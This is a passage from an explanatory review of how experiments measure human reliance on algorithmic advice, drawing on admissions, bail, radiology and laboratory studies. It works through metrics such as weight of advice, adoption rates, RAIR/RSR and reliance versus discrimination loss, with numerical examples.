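If officers respond to scores, a gap of four deciles should usually have a larger effect than a gap of one. Lee and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for each size of gap. They found a mix of positive and negative effects with no clear pattern. A few were statistically significant, but they concluded that the significant ones were probably noise.

A sign error causes part of the jumble. When an applicant's Model 1 score was three deciles higher than the other score, officers admitted 5.31% of applicants if shown the Model 1 score and 1.57% if shown the lower one. By the paper's definition the effect is +3.7 percentage points, but the paper reports −3.7. The sign is reversed for every size of gap between the scores in the group that Model 1 favoured, but not for that group's overall figure. The effects below use the corrected signs and combine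 the two groups in proportion to their size.

| Gap (deciles) | Applicants | Effect, Model 1 higher | Effect, Model 2 higher | Combined | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,375 | −0.7 | −0.3 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3,880 | +1.1 | +1.4 | +1.3 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 2,213 | +3.7 | +1.0 | +2.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 1,156 | −2.8 | +3.7 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 462 | −3.8 | −4.7 | −4.3 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 164 | +2.4 | 0.0 | +1.2 | 2.1 |

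The pattern is now less erratic. The effect has the same sign in both groups at gaps of one, two, three and five deciles, and the combined effect grows over the first three rows, which contain 87% of the disagreements. But it doesn't keep growing, and at five deciles the higher score seems to hurt. That result depends on only about a dozen admissions, so the standard error probably understates the uncertainty.

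Pooling the gaps of two to six deciles gives an effect of 1.1 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4, on a base of about 3%. An interval of 0.3 to 1.9 points would normally count as evidence of reliance, but this grouping was chosen after seeing the results. Six gaps can be split in several ways, so it is not surprising that at least one split looks impressive. The pooled effect is a good hypothesis to test in another admissions round, and it makes "largely invariant" harder to accept.

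### What a null average can hide

Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish officers who ignored the scores from those who used them but discounted small differences. The experiment measures the effect of displaying a score, whether or not anyone looked at it. They attribute the result to the thoroughness of the review, the officers' expertise and the university's advice to treat the score as a rough signal. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment didn't vary any of them.

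The university wanted the score to direct officers' attention, so a high score might get an application read earlier or for longer without changing many decisions. Admission rates can't show that kind of reliance, but data on reading time would help detect it.

Opposite responses could also offset each other. Suppose officers who handle 60% of the applications become 1.5 points more likely to admit when they see the higher score, while the others distrust the tool and become 1.2 points less likely. The average effect is 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.42 points, which matches the published estimate even though every officer responds by at least a point. These responses would still show up in r − b if the analyst fitted a separate decision function for each officer.

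### Ranking admissions officers

The study reports one average for the whole admissions office and doesn't compare officers. Ranking officers would require a record of who read each application and what that person recommended. Lee and colleagues analyse the university's final decision, which may reflect several people's views.

It would also need far more data per officer. If 20 officers shared the 14,305 disagreements equally, each would have about 715, and the standard error for one officer would be about 1.5 points. The difference between two officers would have a standard error of 2.1 points, more than half the admission rate. Reducing one officer's standard error to 0.5 points would take about 6,200 disagreements, or 8,500 applications, more than anyone could read in a season.

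A more informative outcome would help more than extra seasons of data. If officers rated every application from 1 to 100 before the final decision, the analyst could learn something from each rating about how the algorithm's score affected them. Yes-or-no decisions provide little of this information when nearly all of them are no. The analyst would still have to account for different caseloads if, for example, some officers read only engineering applications.

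### Randomising whether a judge sees the tool

In Dane County, researchers randomised whether the judge received the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) at all. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. A clerk numbered cases in the order they arrived. For even-numbered cases, court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA's scores, its recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. The judge got no printout for odd-numbered cases.

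The printout therefore supplied facts as well as predictions, and some of its effect may come from the facts. According to the trial's final report, the prosecutor and the defence lawyer could see it too, so the judge may also have responded to their interpretations of it.

In the first year's data, which cover 1,891 arrested people and one judge, the printout barely changed the overall rate of signature bonds (95% interval from about −4 to +4 percentage points).

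The final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), covers cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019 and finds modest but statistically significant shifts towards the recommendations. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, 45% received a signature bond when the printout was available and 58% when it was not. Cash bail of $500 or less made up most of the difference. There had been signs of such a response in the early data, although the total had barely changed. The shifts had no detectable effect on new crimes or missed court dates, which Griffin and colleagues tentatively attribute to the tool's weak predictions and to bail's lack of deterrent effect.

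Randomising whether judges see the recommendation can also show how often they adopt it when they would otherwise have disagreed, without asking them for a first answer. In the first year's data, the judge went against the hidden recommendation in 30.1% of the cases without a printout. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the printout raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.0. If the printout never turned agreement into disagreement, it turned 5.6/30.1, or 19%, of the disagreements into agreement. The 95% interval is wide, from 6% to 32%. If the judge sometimes reacted against the tool, the true adoption rate is higher, because the 19% is net of those reactions.

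Estimating the effect of switching a defendant's recommendation requires a further assumption, that each recommendation would affect the judge's decisions equally for defendants recommended for a signature bond and those recommended for cash bail. The trial data can't test this assumption. The printout widened the gap in signature-bond rates between the two groups by 12 points, from 28 to 40. If the assumption holds, 12 points is the effect of switching the recommendation for a given defendant, with an interval of 3 to 20. This effect corresponds to an r − b of about 0.006 under the formula that links r − b to causal effects, compared with 0.074 for the raw association.

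### The weight radiologists give to AI

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how much weight doctors give an algorithm relative to their own reading. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Their answers did not affect the patients' care, but the work resembled the remote reading many radiologists do for a living, and the participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the X-rays.

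All the radiologists saw the patient's X-ray, and the researchers randomised whether the radiologists also saw an AI system's probabilities for various conditions, the patient's clinical history, both or neither. The radiologists then used a slider to report the probability that a condition was present. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average distance between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by 18.3%.

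That percentage shows that they responded, but it isn't a weight, because the distance also depends on how far apart the two started. To get a weight, Agarwal and colleagues use odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. Their model is

log odds with AI = w₁ × evidence from the AI + w₂ × log odds without AI.

The evidence from the AI is a log likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often the AI gives such a prediction to patients with the condition than to patients without it. Both weights would equal 1 for someone who updated perfectly, provided the evidence included only what the AI adds to the radiologist's own reading. The estimates are 0.26 for w₁ and 0.88 for w₂.

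Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20% (odds of 0.25), and the AI's prediction is nine times as common among patients with the condition as among those without it. Giving full weight to both would raise the odds to 2.25, or 69%. With the estimated weights of 0.88 on the radiologist's assessment and 0.26 on the AI's prediction, the odds are 0.25^0.88 × 9^0.26 = 0.52, or 34%. The 69% figure would be too high if the AI's prediction was based partly on the same shadow on the X-ray that the radiologist saw. If the information the AI added justified multiplying the odds by only 3, the right answer would be 43%.

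To estimate the weights, the same person must judge the same case with and without the AI. One group of 33 radiologists therefore assessed 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart. Another group of 35 assessed 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. The researchers used a machine-learning model to estimate how informative each AI prediction was, with the pooled opinion of five specialists as the benchmark. They also used other radiologists' readings of the same case to correct for inconsistency in each person's unaided answer.

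The result depends on what the model assumes radiologists regard as new information. The best-fitting version assumes that they overlook the overlap between the AI's evidence and their own. Two versions that account for the overlap fit worse and put w₁ at 0.25 and 0.53. In all three, w₁ is well below w₂, so the finding that radiologists underweight the AI is more secure than the figure of 0.26. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports similar underweighting in a separate experiment where the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a probability.

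The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions raised accuracy when they indicated with high confidence that a condition was absent and lowered it when they were uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. A researcher who looked only at average accuracy might have thought that the radiologists ignored the predictions.

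Agarwal and colleagues also estimate separate weights for each radiologist and find that the weights vary. They need only 100 or 240 readings per person because a slider records small changes of mind. The admissions data would not support such estimates even with thousands of applications per officer.

### When one case affects the next

All these comparisons assume that seeing a prediction in one case doesn't change decisions in others. Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, argue that this is doubtful when the same person decides many cases. A judge who gets risk scores for only half her defendants may ignore them because she wants to treat everyone alike. She might use them much more if she got one for every defendant.

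In their simplest model, the chance that a judge follows the tool when she disagrees with it is q + a × e, where e is the share of her past cases that came with a prediction. Let ρ be the average difference between the tool's recommended decision and her own unaided one, with harsher decisions counted as 1. A trial that shows the prediction in a random half of her cases estimates an effect of ρ(q + a/2). A trial that gives one judge the tool in every case and another judge no tool estimates ρ(q + a), the effect of full adoption. The first design falls short of this by aρ/2.

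In Dane County, the judge imposed cash bail in 25% of cases without the printout, while the tool recommended it in 36%, so ρ is about 0.11. If the 19% adoption rate consists of q = 9% plus half of a = 20%, then with a printout in every case the judge would adopt 29% of the recommendations she disagreed with. The effect on cash bail would then be about 3.3 percentage points instead of 2.1.

The bias can also go the other way. Raji and Liu consider a judge who can act on only a limited number of high-risk warnings, and a decision-maker who stops trusting the tool after seeing its mistakes. In both cases, more exposure reduces reliance, so a trial that shows the prediction half the time overstates the effect of always showing it. An analyst who doesn't know which process dominates can't tell whether the estimate is too high or too low.

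Imai and colleagues tested for spillover between cases and found none. Raji and Liu object that the test reshuffles which cases had printouts but keeps the overall share at half. The test could therefore detect a judge who reacts to the previous case, but not one whose habits depend on how often she sees the tool. Raji and Liu also reassigned the Dane County cases to imaginary judges with different exposure to the tool. For some groups of defendants, the estimated effect changed by up to a factor of ten. Because these simulations take the judges' behaviour as given, they show how much spillover could matter, but not whether it occurred in Wisconsin.

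The admissions experiment is less exposed to this problem. Officers saw a score on every application regardless of the coin flip, and both models' scores looked the same and were about equally accurate, so the randomisation gave officers little reason to change their habits. Another kind of spillover is still possible because places are limited, and an applicant who gains one may displace another. The estimate therefore shouldn't be read as the number of extra places the university would offer if every applicant received the higher score.

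### Designs that vary exposure over time

The simplest response to spillover is to randomise people instead of cases, so that some decision-makers always have the tool and others never do. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They propose adding some participants who gain access at staggered dates and others who lose it at staggered dates.

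Wang and Baiocchi define their effects by the outcomes for patients or defendants, but the same comparisons work for decisions. Imagine such a trial in its tenth week, with these rates of agreement with the algorithm:

| Group in week 10 | Agreement with the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Never had the tool | 60% |
| Sees the tool for the first time | 75% |
| Has had the tool since week 1 | 68% |
| Had the tool for nine weeks and has just lost it | 57% |

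The immediate effect is the 15-point gap between newcomers and people who never had the tool. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term users and newcomers, here −7 points, which might mean that users have grown tired of the alerts. These two add up to the global effect of 8 points, the difference between always and never having the tool. The last row gives what Wang and Baiocchi call the skilling effect, here −3 points, which is how much past exposure has changed people's decisions when the tool is not on screen. In a trial that randomises case by case, the cases without a prediction would also reflect this change, so they would not show how the person decided before the tool arrived.

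The design needs many decision-makers. With five periods, it takes at least ten people to fill every schedule once, and reliable estimates would take far more. Because the design divides participants among many schedules, its estimates are also noisier than those from a case-by-case trial of the same size. Wang and Baiocchi recommend it where a pilot study or experience gives reason to expect behaviour will change.

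These designs are poorly suited to ranking individuals, though, because they compare different people with one another. Measuring one judge's reliance requires her own decisions with and without the tool, or with different scores, which case-by-case randomisation can provide. Long alternating blocks are a compromise, and Agarwal and colleagues' sessions come close to one. Their radiologists moved towards AI predictions shown in the current session but not towards those shown in an earlier one. This suggests the two weeks between sessions was long enough to forget particular predictions, but a general change in how readily someone follows the AI could last much longer.

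## Laboratory experiments that record a judgement before and after the prediction

In a laboratory, a researcher can ask a participant for an answer, show the algorithm's prediction, and then ask again. The first answer serves as an estimate of what the participant would have decided without the prediction. Researchers who study courts have to infer this from other cases. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed use this two-step design.

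### Weight of advice

For numerical answers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer).

If a participant guesses that a man weighs 143 pounds, sees an estimate of 163 and settles on 152, the answer has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the estimate, so the weight given to the advice is 0.45. A weight of 0 means the answer didn't change, and 1 means the participant adopted the advice completely.

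The ratio is unstable when the first answer is close to the advice. If the advice is 163 and the first guess is 162, a final answer of 165 overshoots the advice and gives a weight of 3, while a final answer of 160 gives −2. If the first guess is also 163, the ratio is undefined.

Researchers often replace weights above 1 with 1 and negative weights with 0. This hides people who react against the advice and can bias the average upwards. Suppose a participant ignores the advice, but her second answers differ from her first by 5 units in a random direction. If the advice is 10 units away from her first answer, her weights are either 0.5 or −0.5, and they average 0. After the replacement, they average 0.25.

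Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, also exclude cases where the advice is less than five units from the first answer. They asked 69 people to forecast figures for a city, such as the number of applications for a grant. The researchers chose the advice in advance but presented it as coming from the city's AI system, a personal AI assistant or a human expert. The average weight of advice was 0.38 for the city's system, 0.41 for the assistant and 0.44 for the expert. When they used least squares to fit one weight per source, the weights were 0.65, 0.55 and 0.55. The city's system had the lowest weight by the first method and the highest by the second, but the samples were too small to establish either order.

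Least squares gives more influence to cases where the advice is far from the first answer, which can also reverse the ranking of two participants. Suppose one participant covers all of a 10-unit gap but only 20% of a 100-unit gap. Another ignores the advice in the first case and covers 80% of the gap in the second. Their average weights are 0.6 and 0.4, but their least-squares weights are 0.21 and 0.79. Least squares has the advantage of not dividing by tiny gaps.

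The weight people put on an AI's prediction also varies with their confidence in their own judgement and in the AI. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, participants estimated the probability that people in photographs were over 21, and both kinds of confidence were measured on scales from 0 to 100. The weight on the AI was about 0.03 lower for each additional 10 points of confidence in their own judgement, and about 0.03 higher for each additional 10 points of belief in the AI's accuracy.

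### Identical advice from people and algorithms

The best-known experiments with this measure tested whether people avoid advice from algorithms. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) asked 202 people to estimate someone's weight from a photograph. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some participants read that the figure came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average estimate of earlier participants. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average. The weight of advice averaged 0.45 among participants who were told the advice came from an algorithm and 0.30 among those who were told it came from people.

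The same pattern appeared when participants predicted the chart positions of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and how attractive one person would find another (0.38 against 0.26). Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result of the attraction experiment, and on average the researchers expected people to rely less on the algorithm. The pattern did not hold for 70 national security professionals, who gave little weight to advice from either source.

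Both groups received identical advice, so these experiments give good evidence that the label affected reliance. The figure of 0.45 is a less certain measure of how much the advice itself changed people's answers. People who look at a photograph twice may improve their guess without help, and because the advice was almost exactly right, most improvements would count as movement towards it. This should affect both groups equally, so it should not change the difference between them. Measuring the effect of the advice alone would require a third group that answered twice without advice.

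### Agreement, switching and adoption

When participants choose between two answers, researchers count decisions, because a participant can't move part of the way toward the algorithm's answer. The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the algorithm's. The switching rate is the share of all answers that the participant changed to match the algorithm's. The adoption rate on disagreement, called the "switch fraction" in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), is the number of these switches divided by the number of initial disagreements.

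Let m be the share of first answers that already match the algorithm's, and α the adoption rate on disagreement. If the participant never abandons an answer that the algorithm confirms, then

switching rate = (1 − m)α

agreement rate = m + (1 − m)α.

Agreement with an algorithm is not by itself evidence of reliance on it. Suppose one participant's first answers match the algorithm's 80% of the time, and she never changes her mind. Another participant's first answers match only 50% of the time, but he then adopts the algorithm's answer in 60% of the remaining cases. Both have an agreement rate of 80%, but he changed 30% of his answers after seeing the prediction, while she changed none.

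### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, divide the disagreements according to who was right. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of cases in which a participant adopts correct advice after a wrong first answer. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share in which she keeps a correct first answer despite wrong advice. Here are the results of an imaginary participant who answers 20 yes-or-no questions:

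| First answer | Advice | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Her RAIR is 3/5, or 60%, and her RSR is 3/4, or 75%. The first and last rows don't count towards either. She switched to the algorithm's answer in four of the nine disagreements, so her adoption rate is 44%. Her switching rate is 20% and her agreement rate is 75%.

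Someone who always follows the algorithm has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never follows it has the reverse. A high RAIR may therefore reflect only a general willingness to switch, and a high RSR only a general reluctance. Unlike a loss based on payoffs, neither measure accounts for how serious a mistake is.

Schemmer and colleagues tested the measures on 199 people who judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. They selected the reviews so that the AI was right about half of them. Without explanations, RAIR was 30% and RSR was 72%, so participants switched to correct advice 30% of the time when their first answer was wrong, and to wrong advice 28% of the time when their first answer was right. Because these rates are so close, participants seem to have been reluctant to switch whether the advice was right or wrong, although the researchers interpret the RSR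 as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice.

When the AI highlighted the words behind its prediction, RAIR rose to 39%. RSR fell from 72% to 69%, a difference that could easily be chance. Other kinds of explanation had less selective effects. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations with examples raised RAIR but lowered RSR, as a general increase in reliance would. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that written explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the AI presented its advice, but found no evidence that they helped people tell correct advice from incorrect.

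Sixteen reviews per person are too few to rank individuals by RAIR or RSR. Participants' first answers were right about 55% of the time, so a typical participant had only about four cases for each measure. One different decision would change that measure by about 25 percentage points.

### Advice that favours one diagnosis

The same people can have very different scores with different algorithms. Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, asked 46 people in the UK to decide from a list of symptoms whether imaginary patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The advice for 60 patients came from a model trained on equal numbers of cases of each disease, and the advice for another 60 came from a model trained mostly on dengue cases, a problem known as class imbalance. Participants answered before and after seeing the advice, and each model diagnosed 30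 of its 60 patients correctly.

The researchers were also interested in base-rate neglect, the tendency to give too little weight to how common something is. They told participants that colds were the most common human disease and that dengue was very rare in Europe.

| | Balanced model | Unbalanced model |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 55% | 12% |
| RSR | 58% | 75% |

Von Felten and colleagues suggest that some participants noticed the second model's bias towards dengue and stopped relying on it. The choice of patients may also have contributed. The researchers generated equal numbers of patients with each disease before selecting the cases, so dengue was the correct answer much more often than their description implied. A participant who believed the description would reject many correct diagnoses of dengue, which would lower her RAIR.

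Having three possible answers also makes RSR harder to interpret. If a participant correctly answers "cold", sees the AI suggest dengue, and changes to influenza, her RSR falls as if she had switched to dengue.

The advice also affected participants' first answers in later cases. As participants saw more cases, they became more likely to choose dengue before seeing the advice if the model was unbalanced, and less likely if it was balanced. They had apparently learned from the earlier advice what to expect. Two-step measures miss this influence because they treat the first answer as independent of the algorithm.

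### Advice from language models

Ibrahim and colleagues note that most research on reliance on AI has used systems that predict a single label. A chatbot may instead discuss a question at length without giving a clear recommendation, so there may be no single answer to compare with the participant's.

Experiments can compare groups with different advisers. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked participants to decide on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations did not differ between the groups. This suggests that the advice didn't generally raise or lower donations, but the chatbot could still have persuaded some people to give more and others to give less. Recording each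 person's intended donation before the conversation would help detect such changes.

Participants' ratings of their own reliance are only loosely related to their behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the correlation between how much participants said they relied on the AI and how often they agreed with its advice was 0.43. The ratings therefore explained 18% of the variation in agreement.

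People also decide whether to consult a chatbot at all. In part of Liu and Sinchaisri's experiment, participants had to type a code within a time limit to see the personal assistant's forecast. They obtained it in 51% of rounds when the code had four characters and in 25% when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants did not obtain it in any of the ten rounds. If someone gives advice a weight of 0.6 when she sees it but looks at it only half the time, her overall weight is 0.3, but an experiment that always displays the advice would measure 0.6.

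### Whether asking first changes reliance

Asking people for a judgement before showing them the prediction may itself change how much they rely on it. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that participants have already thought about the case when the advice arrives and may stick to their first answer. They suggest this could explain the low RAIR in their experiment, and cite earlier research in which deciding alone first seemed to reduce over-reliance.

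*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) compared the two procedures. Participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories with help from one of three AI systems. Sixty people saw the advice together with the photograph, and another 75 gave their own answer before seeing the advice. Final accuracy was 57% in the first group and 56% in the second with the least accurate system, 62% and 61% with the middle one, and 68% and 65% with the best. Statistical tests gave no evidence of a difference between the groups.

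Reliance could differ even if accuracy is similar, because giving a first answer could make people reject more good advice and more bad advice, and the effects on accuracy could cancel out. A better experiment would randomise both whether participants answer first and which advice they see. Researchers could then estimate the score effect under each procedure, as in the admissions experiment, and the difference would measure how much answering first changes reliance.

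### Inferring reliance without a first answer

Tejeda and colleagues also developed a model that estimates the adoption rate on disagreement for people who never gave a first answer, based on their accuracy on other cases without the AI. In the group that saw the advice immediately, the researchers switched the AI off for 64 of each person's 256 photographs. Different participants saw different photographs without help, so the researchers could use these answers to estimate both each person's skill and each photograph's difficulty.

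From this information, the model estimates u, the probability that a particular person would classify a particular photograph correctly alone:

log(u/(1 − u)) = s × ability − difficulty,

where s describes how strongly the result for that photograph depends on ability. The model can estimate u even if the person saw the photograph only with advice.

The next step assumes that the person forms her own answer, keeps it if the AI agrees, and otherwise adopts the AI's answer with probability α. When the AI is right, she can be right on her own or by switching, so

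probability of a correct final answer = u + (1 − u)α.

If a decision-maker would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time with correct advice, the adoption rate α is (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 50%. The estimate of 19% for Dane County follows the same reasoning but uses agreement instead of accuracy.

In the full model, α depends on the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which AI system she uses. The model also pulls individual estimates towards the group average, especially when there are few observations.

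When the AI is wrong, the model has to estimate how often the participant would have made the same mistake alone. It assumes that a participant's wrong answers are spread evenly over the 15 incorrect categories, which is doubtful if people and AI systems tend to confuse the same animals. Suppose that when the AI is wrong, a participant who ignores it is also wrong 40% of the time, and half of her mistakes match the AI's. She would give the AI's wrong answer in 20% of these cases, but under the model's assumption the figure without reliance would be only 2.7%. From these cases alone, the model would estimate an adoption rate of 18%, although the true rate is zero.

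Tejeda and colleagues compared the inferred adoption rates with the rates they observed in the group that answered first. In both groups, people adopted advice more often when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall, though the exact rates differed somewhat. The researchers also tested the model on answers they had left out when fitting it. It predicted the main patterns but slightly underestimated how much the advice improved accuracy.

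These comparisons support the model's description of groups better than its estimates for individuals. To validate the model for ranking people, researchers would need to test the same participants under both procedures and compare each person's inferred and observed rates. *Mix and Match* takes a related approach, dividing decision-makers into types that use AI assistance in different ways and inferring those types from their decisions.

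### Two participants who swap places

Different measures of reliance can rank the same people differently, even when every first and final answer is recorded. Participants J and T each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with the same AI, and neither changes an answer that the AI agrees with.

| | J | T |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that differ from the AI's | 10 | 40 |
| Switches to the AI's answer | 6 | 16 |
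| Agreement rate | 96% | 76% |
| Switching rate | 6% | 16% |
| Adoption rate on disagreement | 60% | 40% |

J appears more reliant than T by the agreement and adoption rates, but less reliant by the switching rate. The AI changed more of T's answers because T disagreed with it four times as often. The switching rate is useful for estimating how many decisions the AI affected, but the adoption rate is better for comparing how readily J and T change their answers when they disagree with the AI.

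The first answer can also improve the estimate of reliance above baseline, r − b. An analyst can include it in the case information, X, where it summarises what the participant thought before seeing the advice, including the effect of facts that nobody recorded. Suppose the AI recommends "yes" and "no" equally often, and each participant's adoption rate is the same for both. Changing the recommendation from "no" to "yes" then raises the participant's predicted chance of a final "yes" by α, whatever her first answer was. Under squared loss,

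r − b = 2α²Var(S),

which is 0.18 for J and 0.08 for T. If the analyst leaves out the first answers, and agreement is equally common for both recommendations, the values are 0.42 and 0.14. J's figure is so high mainly because she usually agrees with the AI before seeing its advice.

The value of 0.18 has a causal meaning only if, in the cases where the AI agreed with J, she would have switched to the AI's answer equally often if it had disagreed. Those cases may be easier, which would make her more confident and less willing to switch.

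Chance could also explain why one adoption rate is higher than the other. J's rate is based on only 10 disagreements and has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, compared with 8 for T. An experiment designed to rank people would need many more cases in which their first answers differ from the AI's.

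## Separating how much people rely from how well they choose when to rely

J adopted the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements and T in 40%, but these rates don't show whether either should have switched more or less often. To find out, Guo and colleagues compare a person's results with those of an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They separate the shortfall caused by adopting the AI's answers too often or too rarely from the shortfall caused by adopting them in the wrong cases.

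### Judging a choice by its outcome

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person accepts an AI's answer that turns out to be right or rejects one that turns out to be wrong. Von Felten and colleagues still used this definition in 2025. All three approaches in Raees and Papangelis's review also depend on which answers were correct, but their labels conflict. A switch from a wrong answer to the AI's right one is called "appropriate reliance" in one approach, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third.

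Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) object that this definition judges a choice by an outcome nobody could have known in advance. Suppose the AI predicts that two borrowers with identical loan applications will both repay, but one defaults. By this definition, following the AI was appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when the person accepts the AI's answer in cases where the AI is expected to do better than the person.

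Guo and colleagues add that the usual definition can lead to contradictory advice. Suppose an AI is right in 90 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A person accepts all 10 of its wrong answers and rejects two of its right ones, so she gets 88 right. Ten of her 12 errors count as over-reliance, which suggests that she should follow the AI less. But she would have gotten 90 right by following it every time.

### The scores of an ideal decision-maker

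Guo and colleagues' ideal decision-maker sees the case, the person's own first answer, the AI's answer and any explanation. She knows how likely each answer is to be right given all this, and she picks one of the two. The framework compares four average scores:

- The rational baseline, V₀, is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping the person's first answer or always taking the AI's.
- The rational benchmark, V*, is the score from picking the answer with the higher expected payoff in each case.
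- V(α) is the best score available to someone whose adoption rate on disagreement is α. The ideal decision-maker reaches it by adopting the AI's answer where its expected advantage is greatest, until she has adopted the required share.
- V is the person's actual score.

The rational baseline is a benchmark score to exceed. It is unrelated to baseline reliance, b, which is the error that remains when predicting a person's decisions from the real scores and files.

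The gap between V* and V₀ is the most that good choices between the two answers can add. A photographer who knows only that automatic exposure is usually better than her own settings can do no better than leave it on. One who also knows that it fails in snow, an example from Fok and Weld, can override it there and do better than either policy. Guo and colleagues use this gap as the unit for both losses:

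reliance loss = (V* − V(α)) / (V* − V₀)

discrimination loss = (V(α) − V) / (V* − V₀).

Adding the two losses cancels V(α) and leaves the total shortfall, (V* − V)/(V* − V₀). Reliance loss measures lost payoff rather than distance from the ideal adoption rate, so a rate far from the ideal may reduce the payoff very little if the person and the AI are almost equally likely to be right in most disagreements.

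### Two people who follow the AI equally often

Ruth and Sam answer the same yes-or-no questions, give the same first answers and disagree with the AI in ten cases. A correct answer is worth one point. Cases where they agree with the AI add the same amount to every score and so don't affect the losses.

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
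| Chance the AI is right | 90% | 90% | 80% | 70% | 60% | 60% | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Ruth's final answer | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | own | own | own |
| Sam's final answer | own | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | AI | own | AI | own |

Always following the AI would earn 5.5 points on average, and never following it would earn 4.5, so V₀ is 5.5. The ideal decision-maker adopts the AI's answer in cases 1 to 6 and earns 7.5. The appropriate adoption rate is therefore 60%.

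Ruth and Sam both adopt the AI's answer in seven cases, slightly too many. The best way to adopt seven answers is to add case 7, for a score of 7.3. Their reliance loss is (7.5 − 7.3)/(7.5 − 5.5), or 10%.

Ruth picks exactly those seven cases, so her discrimination loss is zero. Sam keeps his own answer in case 1, where the AI is almost certainly right, and adopts the AI's in case 9, where it is probably wrong. He earns 5.9 points, so his discrimination loss is (7.3 − 5.9)/2, or 70%. Advising Sam to trust the AI a little less would address only a small part of his problem. He still scores higher than either he or the AI would alone, so he would look successful in a study with only those comparisons.

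Actual results on ten cases could easily fail to show the difference. Ruth and Sam differ only in cases 1 and 9, and the probability that Ruth is right in both is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72%. The other 28% of the time, Sam does at least as well.

With many such cases, the luck averages out, and measures based on outcomes distinguish the two. Ruth would adopt 89% of the AI's correct answers and 47% of its wrong ones, compared with 76% and 62% for Sam. But even the ideal decision-maker would adopt 33% of the wrong answers, because the AI is sometimes wrong in cases where following it is the better bet. Without a benchmark, a researcher would call this over-reliance, although nobody with the same information could do better.

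### Ranking by adoption rate and by reliance loss

Suppose three other people answer the same questions and adopt the AI's answer in three, six and seven of the ten cases. The person with seven has the highest adoption rate and the person with three has the lowest. But the person with three has the highest reliance loss (40%), followed by the person with seven (10%) and the person with six (0%). Adopting too rarely and adopting too often both cause reliance loss, so ranking people by loss can't give the same order as ranking them by adoption rate when some are on each side of the ideal.

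The ideal adoption rate also differs from person to person. A specialist whose first answers are usually better than the AI's should adopt few of its answers, while a beginner should adopt many. If both adopt 60%, the specialist may be over-relying and the beginner under-relying. Comparing their adoption rates correctly shows that they switch equally readily, but not which of them needs to change.

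### Estimating the benchmarks

Researchers have to use the experiment to estimate the chances in the second row of the table. This is easy if there are only a few kinds of cases, because they can count how often each answer was right. But a hotel review or a defendant's profile may appear only once or a few times, so Guo and colleagues calculate upper and lower bounds on the benchmark.

The upper bound comes from treating the recorded cases as if they were the full population. If each case appears once, the ideal decision-maker knows which answer turned out right. In the example, one of the two answers is always right, so the ideal decision-maker always chooses correctly and the upper bound is 10 points, well above the true benchmark of 7.5.

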